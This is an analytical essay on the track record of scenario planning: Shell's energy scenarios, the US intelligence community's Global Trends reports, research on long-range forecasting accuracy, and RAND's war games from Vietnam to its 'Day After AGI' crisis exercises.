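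The investment with the clearest link to the early scenarios turned out badly. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market. Jefferson attributes to this line of thinking Shell's purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of nuclear reactor. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, also recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. If Jefferson and Davidson are right, the 1971 scenarios did lead to action, contrary to Wack's account. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought out Shell's share in 1981. Some colleagues had already warned in 1971 that nuclear plants would take a long time to build.

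The evidence for other business decisions is weaker:

- Kleiner wrote that Shell brought back many everyday economies before the crisis and that these put it in an enviable position, but gave no figures.
- An introductory note to Wack's article credits Shell with selling surplus oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while its rivals were stockpiling. It does not show that a scenario prompted the sale.
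- Jefferson recalled persuading the planners of Shell's chemicals business in 1975 that rising orders came from customers rebuilding their stocks, and that the market had not really recovered. The business was considering a major expansion at the time. Jefferson credits the scenarios with helping to make the case, but does not report how much investment Shell cancelled or delayed.

Historians have found better evidence that Shell used the scenarios to influence governments. Shell's chairman discussed some of the early work with the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in late 1971, and planners visited the governments of oil-importing countries in October 1973. Turnbull, who used Wack's papers and British government archives, argues that Shell wanted these countries to save energy because their dependence on oil strengthened the producers and made nationalisation more likely. Former and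 seconded oil company staff brought the ideas into Heath's government and influenced its thinking about energy conservation. Despite the warnings, governments did not prepare in time. Wack's team concluded from the talks that governments would react only after the crisis had begun.

### Other explanations for Shell's success

Kleiner recounts that *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s because of its weak finances, and that Shell later became one of the industry's two breakout leaders. The other, Exxon, did so without Wack's team. Shell also had more room to improve because it started in a weak position.

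Other oil companies also saw trouble coming. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, draws on Wack's archive and mentions a 1967 BP study that predicted that action by OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, would limit supply. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. Kleiner reports that Wack and Newland believed everybody in the industry knew the old order was about to collapse but nobody was prepared to do anything about it. If that is right, Shell's advantage must have come from acting on the knowledge, which is the claim with the weakest evidence.

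Oil companies also made very large profits when the price rose in the crisis. Shell was already less centralised than the other large oil companies before 1973. Wack believed that further decentralisation helped it to adapt quickly, but its existing structure might have made much of that adaptation possible without any scenarios.

Another historian, Bretton Fosbrook, has questioned whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations at all, and attributes much of their fame to self-promotion and business schools. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show the scenarios did influence the company. Andersson's research supports a limited version of Turnbull's claim. From 1974, for example, the planners interviewed Shell's managers and encouraged them to consider exploring outside the OPEC countries. This is good evidence of what the planners recommended, but it doesn't show how much Shell spent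 as a result.

### The record after the 1970s

By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios, including updates. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) draws on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and with former and current executives. Wilkinson had worked on the team, and Kupers had been a senior executive at Shell. They admire the method, which makes their concessions more credible. They report that the company nearly shut the operation down at least three times, and that its leaders struggled for long periods to see its value. They also found no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than its rivals, and they call the story of the 1970s oil crises a "mythology".

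In the 1980s, Shell's top managers largely ignored scenarios about economic growth and shifts in global power. Some people at Shell later said this was because the team had not listened to executives' concerns, while others said the scenarios dealt too much with the world and too little with oil.

One of Shell's better predictions dates from the 1980s. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, report that scenarios in 1982 and 1984 allowed for a sharp fall in the oil price, and that one suggested $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. Newland made the point to the managing directors in 1982 by reciting "Humpty Dumpty" to describe OPEC's future. The market collapsed in 1986.

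The same article lists China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the new scale of terrorism among the developments that Shell missed or underestimated. The backlash shows a weakness in Wack's approach: planners can mistake a trend that people could resist for one that is already determined. In the 1990s Shell's planners came to regard free markets, globalisation and new technology as forces to which there was no alternative, and they built both 1998 scenarios on that assumption. Shortly afterwards, violent protests in Seattle contributed to the breakdown of world trade talks. Comparing the two scenarios could not have revealed the mistake, because both contained it.

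Expectations for nuclear power were also wrong. In a scenario update from January 1976, nuclear plants generated nearly half of all electricity by 1990, although the update also included a case in which nuclear power fell short of expectations. Shell withdrew its support for nuclear power in 1978 because of the long lead times.

Shell sometimes had a useful warning and did not use it. In a 1979 paper that Andersson found in the archive, its planners discussed public opposition to large industrial projects and advised the company to get involved early and to bring the people affected into its planning. In 1995 Shell seriously damaged its reputation by planning to sink Brent Spar, an oil storage facility, at sea. Kleiner thought the scenarios might have helped it avoid this, as well as some extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s.

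Adding a detailed computer model did not prevent surprises. For its 2007 energy scenarios, Shell built a model of the world's energy system, with inputs as specific as the efficiency of household appliances. Within a few years, the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident did not match the model. But the planners had also used it to study a deep recession, so when the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, they could present recession scenarios to Shell's executive committee within days.

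### The energy-transition scenarios

Shell's planners were thinking about the move away from oil long before the company presented itself as part of it. According to Jefferson, in a scenario book from January 1977 they identified solar panels as the most likely challenger to coal and nuclear power. They suggested that the cost of panels might fall by 90% between 1985 and 2000, but that panels would have no major impact before the first few decades of the 21st century. This timing was broadly right. But Andersson found almost no mention of climate change in the scenario archive before the late 1980s, and a confidential Shell report on the greenhouse effect from 1988 is missing from the archive.

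In 2008 Shell published two energy scenarios that ran to 2050. In *Scramble*, countries rush to secure fuel and deal with climate change late. In *Blueprints*, local efforts to cut emissions spread and governments act earlier. Shell published another pair in 2013. In *Mountains*, governments are strong, natural gas is plentiful and emissions are moderated. In *Oceans*, markets lead, oil and coal remain important and the climate changes dramatically.

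Shell says that such scenarios affect its own decisions. The foreword to *Signals & Signposts*, Shell's update to the 2008 pair, says that they had "influenced our own strategic direction" and argues that natural gas must make a growing contribution to the world's energy. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom were economists at Shell, went further and wrote that the company based several key portfolio decisions in a 2004 strategy review on scenario planning. Shell's head of scenarios was more careful in an interview with EarthSky, crediting scenarios with good decisions in the 1970s but adding that all business decisions have a variety of influences.

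Vecchiato's case study of Shell's ventures in Russia comes closer to connecting scenarios with investments. Shell entered Russia in the mid-1990s, and its managers made extensive use of scenarios in which gas, rather than oil, was the main fuel of the future. The link is plausible because the scenarios addressed a choice the managers faced. However, a company with large gas interests already has a reason to favour a future that runs on gas, so the managers may have used the scenarios to justify their strategy as much as to shape it.

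The evidence that the scenarios help Shell to communicate is clearer. Wilkinson and Kupers found apparently unanimous agreement that they were valuable in dealing with outsiders. Shell has used them in speeches, to gain access to governments and to build contacts with campaign groups. It also wrote scenarios for state oil companies in countries such as Kuwait and Nigeria. One planner who spent a year developing scenarios with the Chinese government said the work gave insights into its thinking that ordinary business talks would not. Shell's website promotes the "impact and influence" of its scenarios with praise from outsiders, including the writer Tim Harford, who says the process enriched his own writing.

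Andersson argues that the scenarios were mainly meant to influence outsiders from the beginning, and that Shell responded to talk of limited resources and tighter regulation by presenting futures in which multinational companies led the way to prosperity. Many of the scenario sets did contrast an open, market-led world with a troubled one dominated by governments. But Shell could have used the scenarios internally as well as to influence outsiders. It released no public versions of its global scenarios until 1992, and from then on it released them only after its own managers had had time to use them.

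We can be fairly confident that Shell's energy-transition scenarios served as public communication, but the evidence that they affected investment comes mostly from Shell itself. We lack evidence that could settle the question, such as board papers showing that Shell changed or cancelled a project because it did badly in one of the scenarios.

### What one famous success can show

People chose to study Shell because it had done well, and they usually describe its first major set of scenarios. We hear much less about companies that wrote scenarios and then failed. This selection would make the method look good even if it had no effect. Thirty-four rounds with two scenarios each would come to 68 scenarios, and a few would probably resemble later events by luck.

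There is also no company much like Shell that faced the same crisis without scenarios, so we can't isolate what they contributed. Exxon is the obvious candidate for comparison, but it differed from Shell in many other ways, and it prospered too.

Most of the people who gave accounts of Shell's scenarios also had a stake in whether the scenarios had worked. Wack, Jefferson and Wilkinson had all worked on them, and several of their former colleagues went on to sell the method as consultants. Their accounts are valuable evidence of what happened inside the company, particularly where they admit failures, but weak evidence that scenarios caused its success. This weakness matters beyond Shell because one American government report estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed had used Shell's process or one derived from it.

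Shell's history does support the narrower conclusion that managers are more likely to use scenarios when planners talk to them repeatedly about the decisions they face. Wack wrote that when managers made no use of later scenarios, it was always because the planners had not addressed the managers' deepest concerns. After the neglect of the 1980s, a new head of the team, Kees van der Heijden, began interviewing Shell's leaders about their concerns before writing anything. His successor spent six months on more than 100 interviews, each lasting three or four hours. Since then, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, leaders have rarely dismissed scenarios as irrelevant or too dangerous to share, though they have sometimes asked for rewrites.

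Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) similarly conclude in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell's later scenarios had a far deeper impact because senior leaders took more responsibility for them, even if the scenarios were perhaps less farsighted. Making the practice last also took training and a redesign of the company's whole planning system. Napier Collyns, a veteran of the original team, complained that many organisations had reduced years of research and conversation to a three- or four-day workshop, after which people went back to working as before.

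Most officials receive a published AI scenario with even less preparation than such a workshop involves, because its writers have usually never asked them what they have to decide. More conversation would probably make officials more likely to act on the scenario, but it would not make the scenario more accurate. Shell's managers, for example, acted on the scenario that favoured nuclear power.

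## Global Trends: US intelligence looks two decades ahead

The US National Intelligence Council produces long-term analysis for the American intelligence agencies. Between 1997 and 2021 it published seven *Global Trends* reports, each covering the next 15 to 20 years. It wrote them for whoever was about to run the government, whereas Shell's planners wrote for managers they could interview first. The reports were public, so outsiders can compare them with what happened.

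### Trends first, then stories

The 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* says the series is meant to give policymakers a framework early in each administration, while they are writing their national security strategy. When the fourth report came out, the council's parent agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, said the series was also meant to prompt public discussion of possible responses (ODNI, 2008).

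The 2021 edition begins with trends that the analysts were fairly confident about, such as population change. It then considers how people and governments might react, and ends with five scenarios for 2040. Some editions presented their scenarios as fiction. ImpactAlpha describes one from the 2017 edition, in which a national security adviser in 2032 looks back on a nuclear explosion in a South Asian desert that ended the world's complacency.

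Each Global Trends report drew on more people than the one before. The first relied mainly on colleagues inside the agencies, but by 2008 hundreds of people were taking part. Some of the method came from Shell. Peter Schwartz, who had led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, and Alexander Van de Putte, who co-wrote a history of that team, both helped construct the 2008 scenarios.

The reports therefore had an intended reader and were well timed, but they did not address any particular decision. A national security strategy covers everything from aircraft carriers to vaccines, and the National Intelligence Council had a rule against recommending policies. Its chairman, Thomas Fingar, wrote in the foreword to *Global Trends 2025* (2008) that people had debated the previous edition in government offices and university courses, and that analysts had used ideas from the new one in other intelligence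 reports. He offered only anecdotal evidence of influence on participants outside the government, and did not name a decision that had changed. He also considered writing the report as important as the report itself, which fits the studies suggesting that people learn more from making scenarios than from reading them.

### *Global Trends 2025* and what happened

Two intelligence scholars, James Wirtz and Roger George, reviewed the 2008 report when its target date was near. According to *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), they complained that scholars and practitioners had spent little time studying why some long-range estimates are accurate and others wrong. They concluded that several analytical biases had shaped the 2008 report.

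Some of its main expectations are easy to check.

| What the council expected in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| On current trends, China would have the world's second-largest economy by 2025 | China overtook Japan in 2010 |
| Oil production outside OPEC would not keep pace with demand, and output would be concentrated in unstable regions | Shale drilling made the United States the world's largest oil producer |
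| New energy technologies would probably not be commercially viable and widespread by 2025 | Solar and wind became some of the cheapest sources of new electricity, though fossil fuels still supplied most energy |
| Terrorism could lose some of its appeal if Middle Eastern economies grew and youth unemployment fell | Islamic State seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and later lost them |
| Brazil, Russia, India and China were unlikely to challenge the international system as Germany and Japan once had | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 |

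The council correctly predicted China's rise but expected it to take much longer than it did. It did worse on technology, as shale drilling and solar power both advanced faster than it expected. It had correctly identified solar panels, wind and better batteries as the most likely route to a quick energy transition, but considered such a transition unlikely. This suggests the same method may work poorly for AI, where most of the uncertainty is about how fast the technology will advance.

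The council hedged some of its expectations. For example, it thought a war of conquest by a rising power unlikely, but wrote that it could not rule out a return to the arms races and territorial expansion of the 19th century.

The four scenarios are harder to check. The council wrote that none of them was necessarily likely and that together they did not cover all possible futures, so no event could have proved them wrong. In one, new powers replace the West as the world's leaders. In another, governments neglect climate change until severe effects surprise them. In the third, India and China fight over vital resources, and in the last, networks of activists and other groups take over the environmental agenda from governments. Indian and Chinese soldiers did fight a deadly battle in 2020, but over a disputed border.

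### The pandemic warning

The same report included a text box on pandemics, which the blog grizzom (2021) reprinted a year into COVID-19 in *Potential Emergence of a Global Pandemic (2008)*. The council described a new respiratory illness that spreads easily and has no adequate treatment or vaccine. It thought bird flu was a likely source, but also named the SARS coronavirus. The disease would probably appear first in a densely populated place where people live close to animals, as in parts of China and Southeast Asia. Poor monitoring would delay its discovery, travellers with no symptoms would carry it abroad despite travel restrictions, and new waves would follow every few months.

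Most of this happened. A relative of the SARS virus spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019, often through people without symptoms, and returned in waves. People still dispute whether it came from animals, as in the scenario, or from a laboratory accident. The council's worst case was much deadlier than the real pandemic, with tens of millions of deaths in the United States and hundreds of millions in the rest of the world. COVID-19 killed a little over a million Americans and probably between 15 and 30 million people worldwide.

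The warning was good, and the council reached it by working through, step by step, how a known danger would get out of control. This took little long-range prediction, because SARS had spread from southern China only five years earlier and bird flu was already infecting people in Asia.

There is little sign that the warning changed how governments prepared. According to the text box, health organisations were already working on vaccines for pandemic influenza. Axios' *A new science of prediction* counts the United States among the countries that failed to anticipate and respond to COVID-19 despite repeated outbreaks of new diseases and countless reports and war games about such a pandemic. With so many similar warnings, this one probably made little difference.

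An official could have used the passage, because it identified late detection as a weak point. But the council did not estimate how likely such a pandemic was in any given year, or suggest who should improve detection and what that would cost. A health ministry that wanted to act on the passage would have had to work out these details itself.

### Terrorism and straight lines

*Global Trends 2015* came out at the end of 2000. According to The Washington Times (2012), the report predicted that terrorists would keep attacking American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, and did not mention al-Qaeda. About nine months later, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States.

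*What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (Pavgi, 2014) quotes passages in which the council expected state-sponsored terrorism to give way to loose international networks that would use information technology and shelter in badly governed countries. This fairly describes al-Qaeda and, later, Islamic State. But the council did not foresee where such a group would attack, which an official deciding whether to strengthen cockpit doors needed to know. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that people inside and outside the agencies had noticed the trend but lacked the imagination to see that something like the September 11 attacks could happen.

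Gregory Treverton was chairing the council when 2015 arrived, and looked back at how the report had done. In *Lessons in Thinking about the Future* (Treverton, 2021), he judged that it had done "pretty well" but relied too much on straight-line projection. Globalisation looked promising in the late 1990s, and the report projected that it would continue. For instance, it forecast that the world economy would return to the high growth rates of the 1960s. Treverton had made the same mistake in a book finished before September 2001. When he noticed it, he used the last chapter to ask what could upset the book's picture of the future, and came up with a major terrorist attack on the United States and a global recession, both of which happened. The writers of an AI scenario could do the same exercise in an afternoon.

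Not all the errors in the series came from extrapolating trends. In the 1997 report, the council expected North Korea to be transformed within 15 years and military tension on the peninsula to disappear. That dramatic break never came. Analysts who read Treverton and decided to expect more upheaval might have better anticipated the end of the globalisation boom, but they might also have made more mistakes like the one about Korea.

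### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Horowitz and Philip Tetlock criticised the series in *Foreign Policy* in 2012. Tetlock's experiments had shown that imagining many scenarios can distort experts' probabilities. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes a passage in which the two doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead, but wanted the council to find out by giving explicit probabilities that people could test.

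Without probabilities, we often can't tell whether the council was right. In 2000 it wrote that Iraq could develop a nuclear weapon by 2015. Iraq did not, and after the invasion of 2003 American forces found no active programme. But "could" might mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, so the outcome doesn't show that the council was wrong. David Gordon, one of the report's main authors, told Pavgi that it was never meant as a set of predictions. He may be right, but he could have said the same whatever had happened. If the council had given 100 separate statements a 20% chance each, we could now check whether about 20 had come true.

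Probabilities also help people decide how much to spend. Suppose better disease monitoring costs $2 billion a year and would prevent $200 billion of damage in a severe pandemic. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of such a pandemic is above 1% a year. A finance minister cannot learn from a vivid description of the pandemic whether the chance is above or below 1%.

*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, doubts that slightly better odds would improve policy. It also raises the worry that officials would gain an unfounded sense of accuracy and react to futures that were still guesses. Accuracy is also a strange measure of success, because policy can change the outcome. A warning that led a government to prevent a disaster would count as a mistake. In 1997 the council correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would not be ruling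 Iraq in 2010, but only because the United States invaded and removed him.

Another worry is that officials will ignore any scenario given a low probability. Treverton believes that intelligence agencies already pay too much attention to how likely an event is and too little to how much it would matter. He thinks analysts should cover a consequential event even if its probability is low or unknown. This is a good reason to include unlikely futures, but a weaker reason to hide that they are unlikely.

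Readers who get no probabilities tend to supply their own. Around 2010, climate researchers agreed on four standard pathways for greenhouse gases without saying how likely each one was. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre it reaches in 2100. It assumes rapid population growth, slow technical progress and a huge expansion of coal, which put it near the top of what researchers had projected for a world without climate policy. Many later studies nevertheless called it "business as usual", and readers took its results for the expected future. RCP8.5 is useful to an engineer checking whether a sea wall would survive an extreme case, but an economist estimating expected damage would also need to include other cases and weight them by likelihood.

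On balance, the case for giving probabilities is stronger, provided forecasters make clear how rough they are. The finance minister in the example does not need to know whether the chance is 2.1% or 2.4%, and "somewhere between 1% and 4%" would be enough. Probabilities are harder to use when informed people disagree so much that their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they may for many decisions about AI. Publishing the estimates then shows the minister the disagreement but does not settle what to do.

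### Turning scenarios into questions

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. They argued, in Axios' summary, that scenarios are often too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow. They suggested writing several scenarios, then looking for clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give an early indication of which future is arriving. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions, and planners use them as signposts.

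As a simplified example, suppose AI systems speed up their own development in one scenario and progress stalls in the other. Forecasters estimate the chance that the length of software tasks the best model can complete will double in the next six months. Suppose we put that chance at 90% in the first scenario and 20% in the second. If forecasters give the doubling a 55% chance overall, they are implicitly treating the two scenarios as equally likely, because half of 90% plus half of 20% is 55%. If the doubling then happens, the chance of the first scenario rises from 50% to about 82% (45 divided by 55). If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 11%.

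The advantage is that forecasters can learn within months whether they were right, whereas the council had to wait until 2025 to check *Global Trends 2025*. The council had also promised in that report to help readers recognise signposts, but its list of key uncertainties included items as broad as whether "global markets recede", which nobody can date to a particular day.

The proposal depends on choosing the right questions, and people are often bad at seeing which events will matter. Axios gives the example of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique that won its discoverers a Nobel Prize in 2020. Journalists ignored the original paper when it appeared in 2012. The 90% and 20% in the AI example are also guesses, and the arithmetic assumes that one of the two scenarios must come true. If the real future matches neither, the calculation will still divide all the probability between them.

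### Accuracy after 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides some evidence on how far ahead experts can see. The researchers scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group had also estimated the chance that various borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

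On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2 (lower is still better), specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. The specialists also raised false alarms less often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They averaged 0.097, and the others averaged 0.092. Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year as errors on nuclear weapons. At 25 years the forecasters still had some skill on borders, but not much. They scored about 0.15, while someone who knew in advance that 23% of the borders would change, and gave every border a 23% chance, would have scored about 0.17.

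Many of them also had trouble with how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 19% chance of happening within ten years and 41% within 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this. They may have expected the risk to decline, but the researchers think they more likely stayed too close to their first number.

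The forecasts of nuclear war show a danger in rewarding accuracy. On average, the proliferation specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. The Brier score also adds little penalty for being overconfident that a disaster won't happen. If one does happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.98, which is not much worse. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which would double the penalty from 2.3 for the first forecaster to 4.6 for the second.

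These results come from a few dozen people who spent about a minute on each country. Their answer sheet had no option between 0% and 10%, and 65% of their answers were 0%. The researchers acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a calm period. The results are encouraging for long-range probabilities about things that change slowly, which in AI might include the number of countries able to make the most advanced chips, but they give little support to anyone who claims to know the year AI will take over AI research.

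### The end of the series

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote *Global Trends*, and cancelled the new edition, which was already in draft. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* justified the closure by saying that the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and judged that it broke professional standards of analysis and that its agenda "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The closure was part of a reorganisation meant to save more than $700 million a year, though ODNI gave no figure for this unit.

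Former officials told the *New York Times* that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever had a political agenda. A column in The National Interest, *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, called the accusations nonsensical, arguing that few intelligence products are as far removed from current policy disputes. Sullivan had a stake in the argument, since analysts did much of the work on the draft under the Biden administration. But the critics' explanation fits an earlier episode. In March 2025, Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* reported that the agencies' annual threat assessment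 had left out climate change, which they had long called a "threat multiplier". Gabbard said she had given no instruction to avoid the subject and had focused on the most direct and critical threats.

ODNI objected that the draft broke analytic standards and conflicted with the president's priorities. The analysis may have been poor, but ODNI's fact sheet did not say which standards the draft had broken. Conflict with the president's priorities is not evidence of poor analysis. A report about the 2040s is most useful to a president when it describes something the current strategy overlooks, and analysts whose unit can be closed for describing such things will learn to leave them out.

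The series was probably easier to cancel because it had little record of use. Its defenders could point to good warnings about pandemics and migration, but not to a presidential decision that those warnings had changed. Treverton has the impression, from what he admits is a small sample, that officials accept bad news more readily when it comes from a formal method, because the method makes the warning less personal. *Global Trends* relied more on consultation and judgement, which are easier to dismiss as somebody's opinion.

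A later president could revive the series, but a new team would need months to write a report, and the reports were most useful at the start of a term. ODNI still publishes its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, and the March 2026 edition has a section on AI. But the assessment deals mainly with the following year, which is too short for measures with long lead times.

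## RAND's exercises: from nuclear war to a crisis over advanced AI

No country has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so military planners in the 1950s had no past cases to learn from. Herman Kahn, who spent that decade at RAND, argued that invented cases could partly fill the gap, and in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) he treated scenarios as artificial case histories. Writing out, step by step, how a crisis might turn into a war would make analysts face details they could avoid in a general argument, and might reveal possibilities they had missed. He did not offer these scenarios as predictions.

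An invented case can't teach everything a real one can, because its writer decides how it ends, while a real war may end in a way nobody expected. In a game, several people make the decisions, so no single person controls the outcome. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked with RAND, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent in a game may do one of those things.

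### RAND's first political games

In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about how nuclear weapons would change war and international politics. To find out, they created the first political-military simulations, known as the Cold War Games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who watched only one group play could have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion about how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis.

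RAND's researchers made fairly modest claims for the method. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued games for teaching, for trying out strategies before they were used in reality, and for finding problems that needed more research. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared decisions and escalation in games with those in real crises. In the same year, Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in a series of internal drafts. Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the whole exchange, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

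RAND also asked experts for forecasts directly. In its Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own over several rounds. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used it for a long-range forecast in 1964. Their panels were roughly right that people would be able to search large central stores of information by computer, but they also expected a permanent moon base by 1984 and fusion power by 2000. Most of the experts were too optimistic about space and energy, and pooling their answers could not correct that.

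### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Vietnam War is an unusually good test of political-military games. Between 1962 and 1967, the US Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military commanders, ran a series of these games, called SIGMA, on the conflict in Southeast Asia.

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were considering a theory from Walt Rostow, a senior planner at the State Department, that gradually increasing attacks on North Vietnam would persuade it to stop supporting the communist insurgents in the South. The Joint Staff ran two games that year in which players tried this strategy. In the April game, three teams of about 15 people played two moves, according to the archive record of the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. One team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another represented North Vietnam and the insurgents, and the third represented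 China. The teams sent their decisions to a control group of experts, who used their judgement to decide what would happen next.

North Vietnam sent more troops south instead of giving in, and the American team had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage the United States' reputation. The September game had more senior players, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. General Earle Wheeler, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led the North Vietnamese team, as Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. That game ended in stalemate. In its fictional calendar, the United States sent in a marine force on 26 February 1965, ten days before marines actually landed in Vietnam on 8 March.

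The matching dates were probably luck. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes a more important result, which is that American bombing kept leading to a long and costly war even though the scenarios, rules and players changed over the years. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the control group's assumptions about North Vietnamese determination and American public opinion did much to produce it. At a discussion recorded in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), Jacquelyn Schneider said these assumptions were mostly good guesses, and that another hundred runs might have ended very differently.

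The games had little visible effect on policy. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective, and apparently got no answer. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to the president. They write that the games made John McCone, the director of the CIA, less confident in bombing. If so, the effect was limited, because a month after the April game McCone was arguing that if the United States attacked the North, it should hit hard. Other participants and senior officials dismissed the games as biased. They complained that the control group gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara complained that it gave too much to human emotions.

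Part of the explanation is political. H.R. McMaster, a historian and former national security adviser, told the Hoover audience that Johnson wanted to avoid a controversial decision before the November election. Schneider suspects that officials used the games to keep the military chiefs busy in the meantime. The 1965 game began on 26 July, after Johnson had largely made up his mind. Two days later, he announced a large increase in troops.

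The analysis also had gaps. The historian Mark Moyar complained that the players never properly explored much heavier bombing or an invasion of North Vietnam. Most of the games also assumed that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would too. Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a related study in 1964, admitted that he had no alternative strategy that might have prevented a communist victory.

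The failure was mainly in how officials used the games. The planners had asked whether gradual bombing would work, and they got the right answer. But an adviser who believed that losing Vietnam meant losing Southeast Asia could accept that bombing would probably fail and still recommend trying it. To change that adviser's mind, the games would have had to test whether the rest of the region would fall too. A panel of senior CIA analysts questioned that belief in June 1964, without a game, and had no apparent effect on policy either.

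### A two-hour meeting about AGI

RAND now runs short exercises called "Day After AGI", adapted from a method it developed for earlier security problems. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that the exercises are meant to help the US government prepare for crises. They expect the government to make much of its AI policy in response to particular crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to legislate for them all in advance.

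Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's.

An expert first briefs the players, using invented intelligence reports and news that leave important facts unknown. The players ask questions, discuss what the country's goals should be, compare options drafted by their fictional staff and recommend a course of action to the president. The scenario then moves forward in time, and a second briefing gives them new facts, usually bad ones. They decide again, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have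 done before the crisis.

A note-taker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. They list the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, players wished they had.

By October 2025 RAND had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who described the aim as preparedness and not prediction. That works out at 13 or 14 people per run. RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. (The organisation has also published a set of eight possible AGI futures, which is a separate project.)

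### Two Moonshots

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario in their *Infinite Potential* report. Girven says the players included experienced policymakers.

At the start, the players learn that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

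The players could not easily tell whether either claim was realistic, and much of the discussion was about that. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

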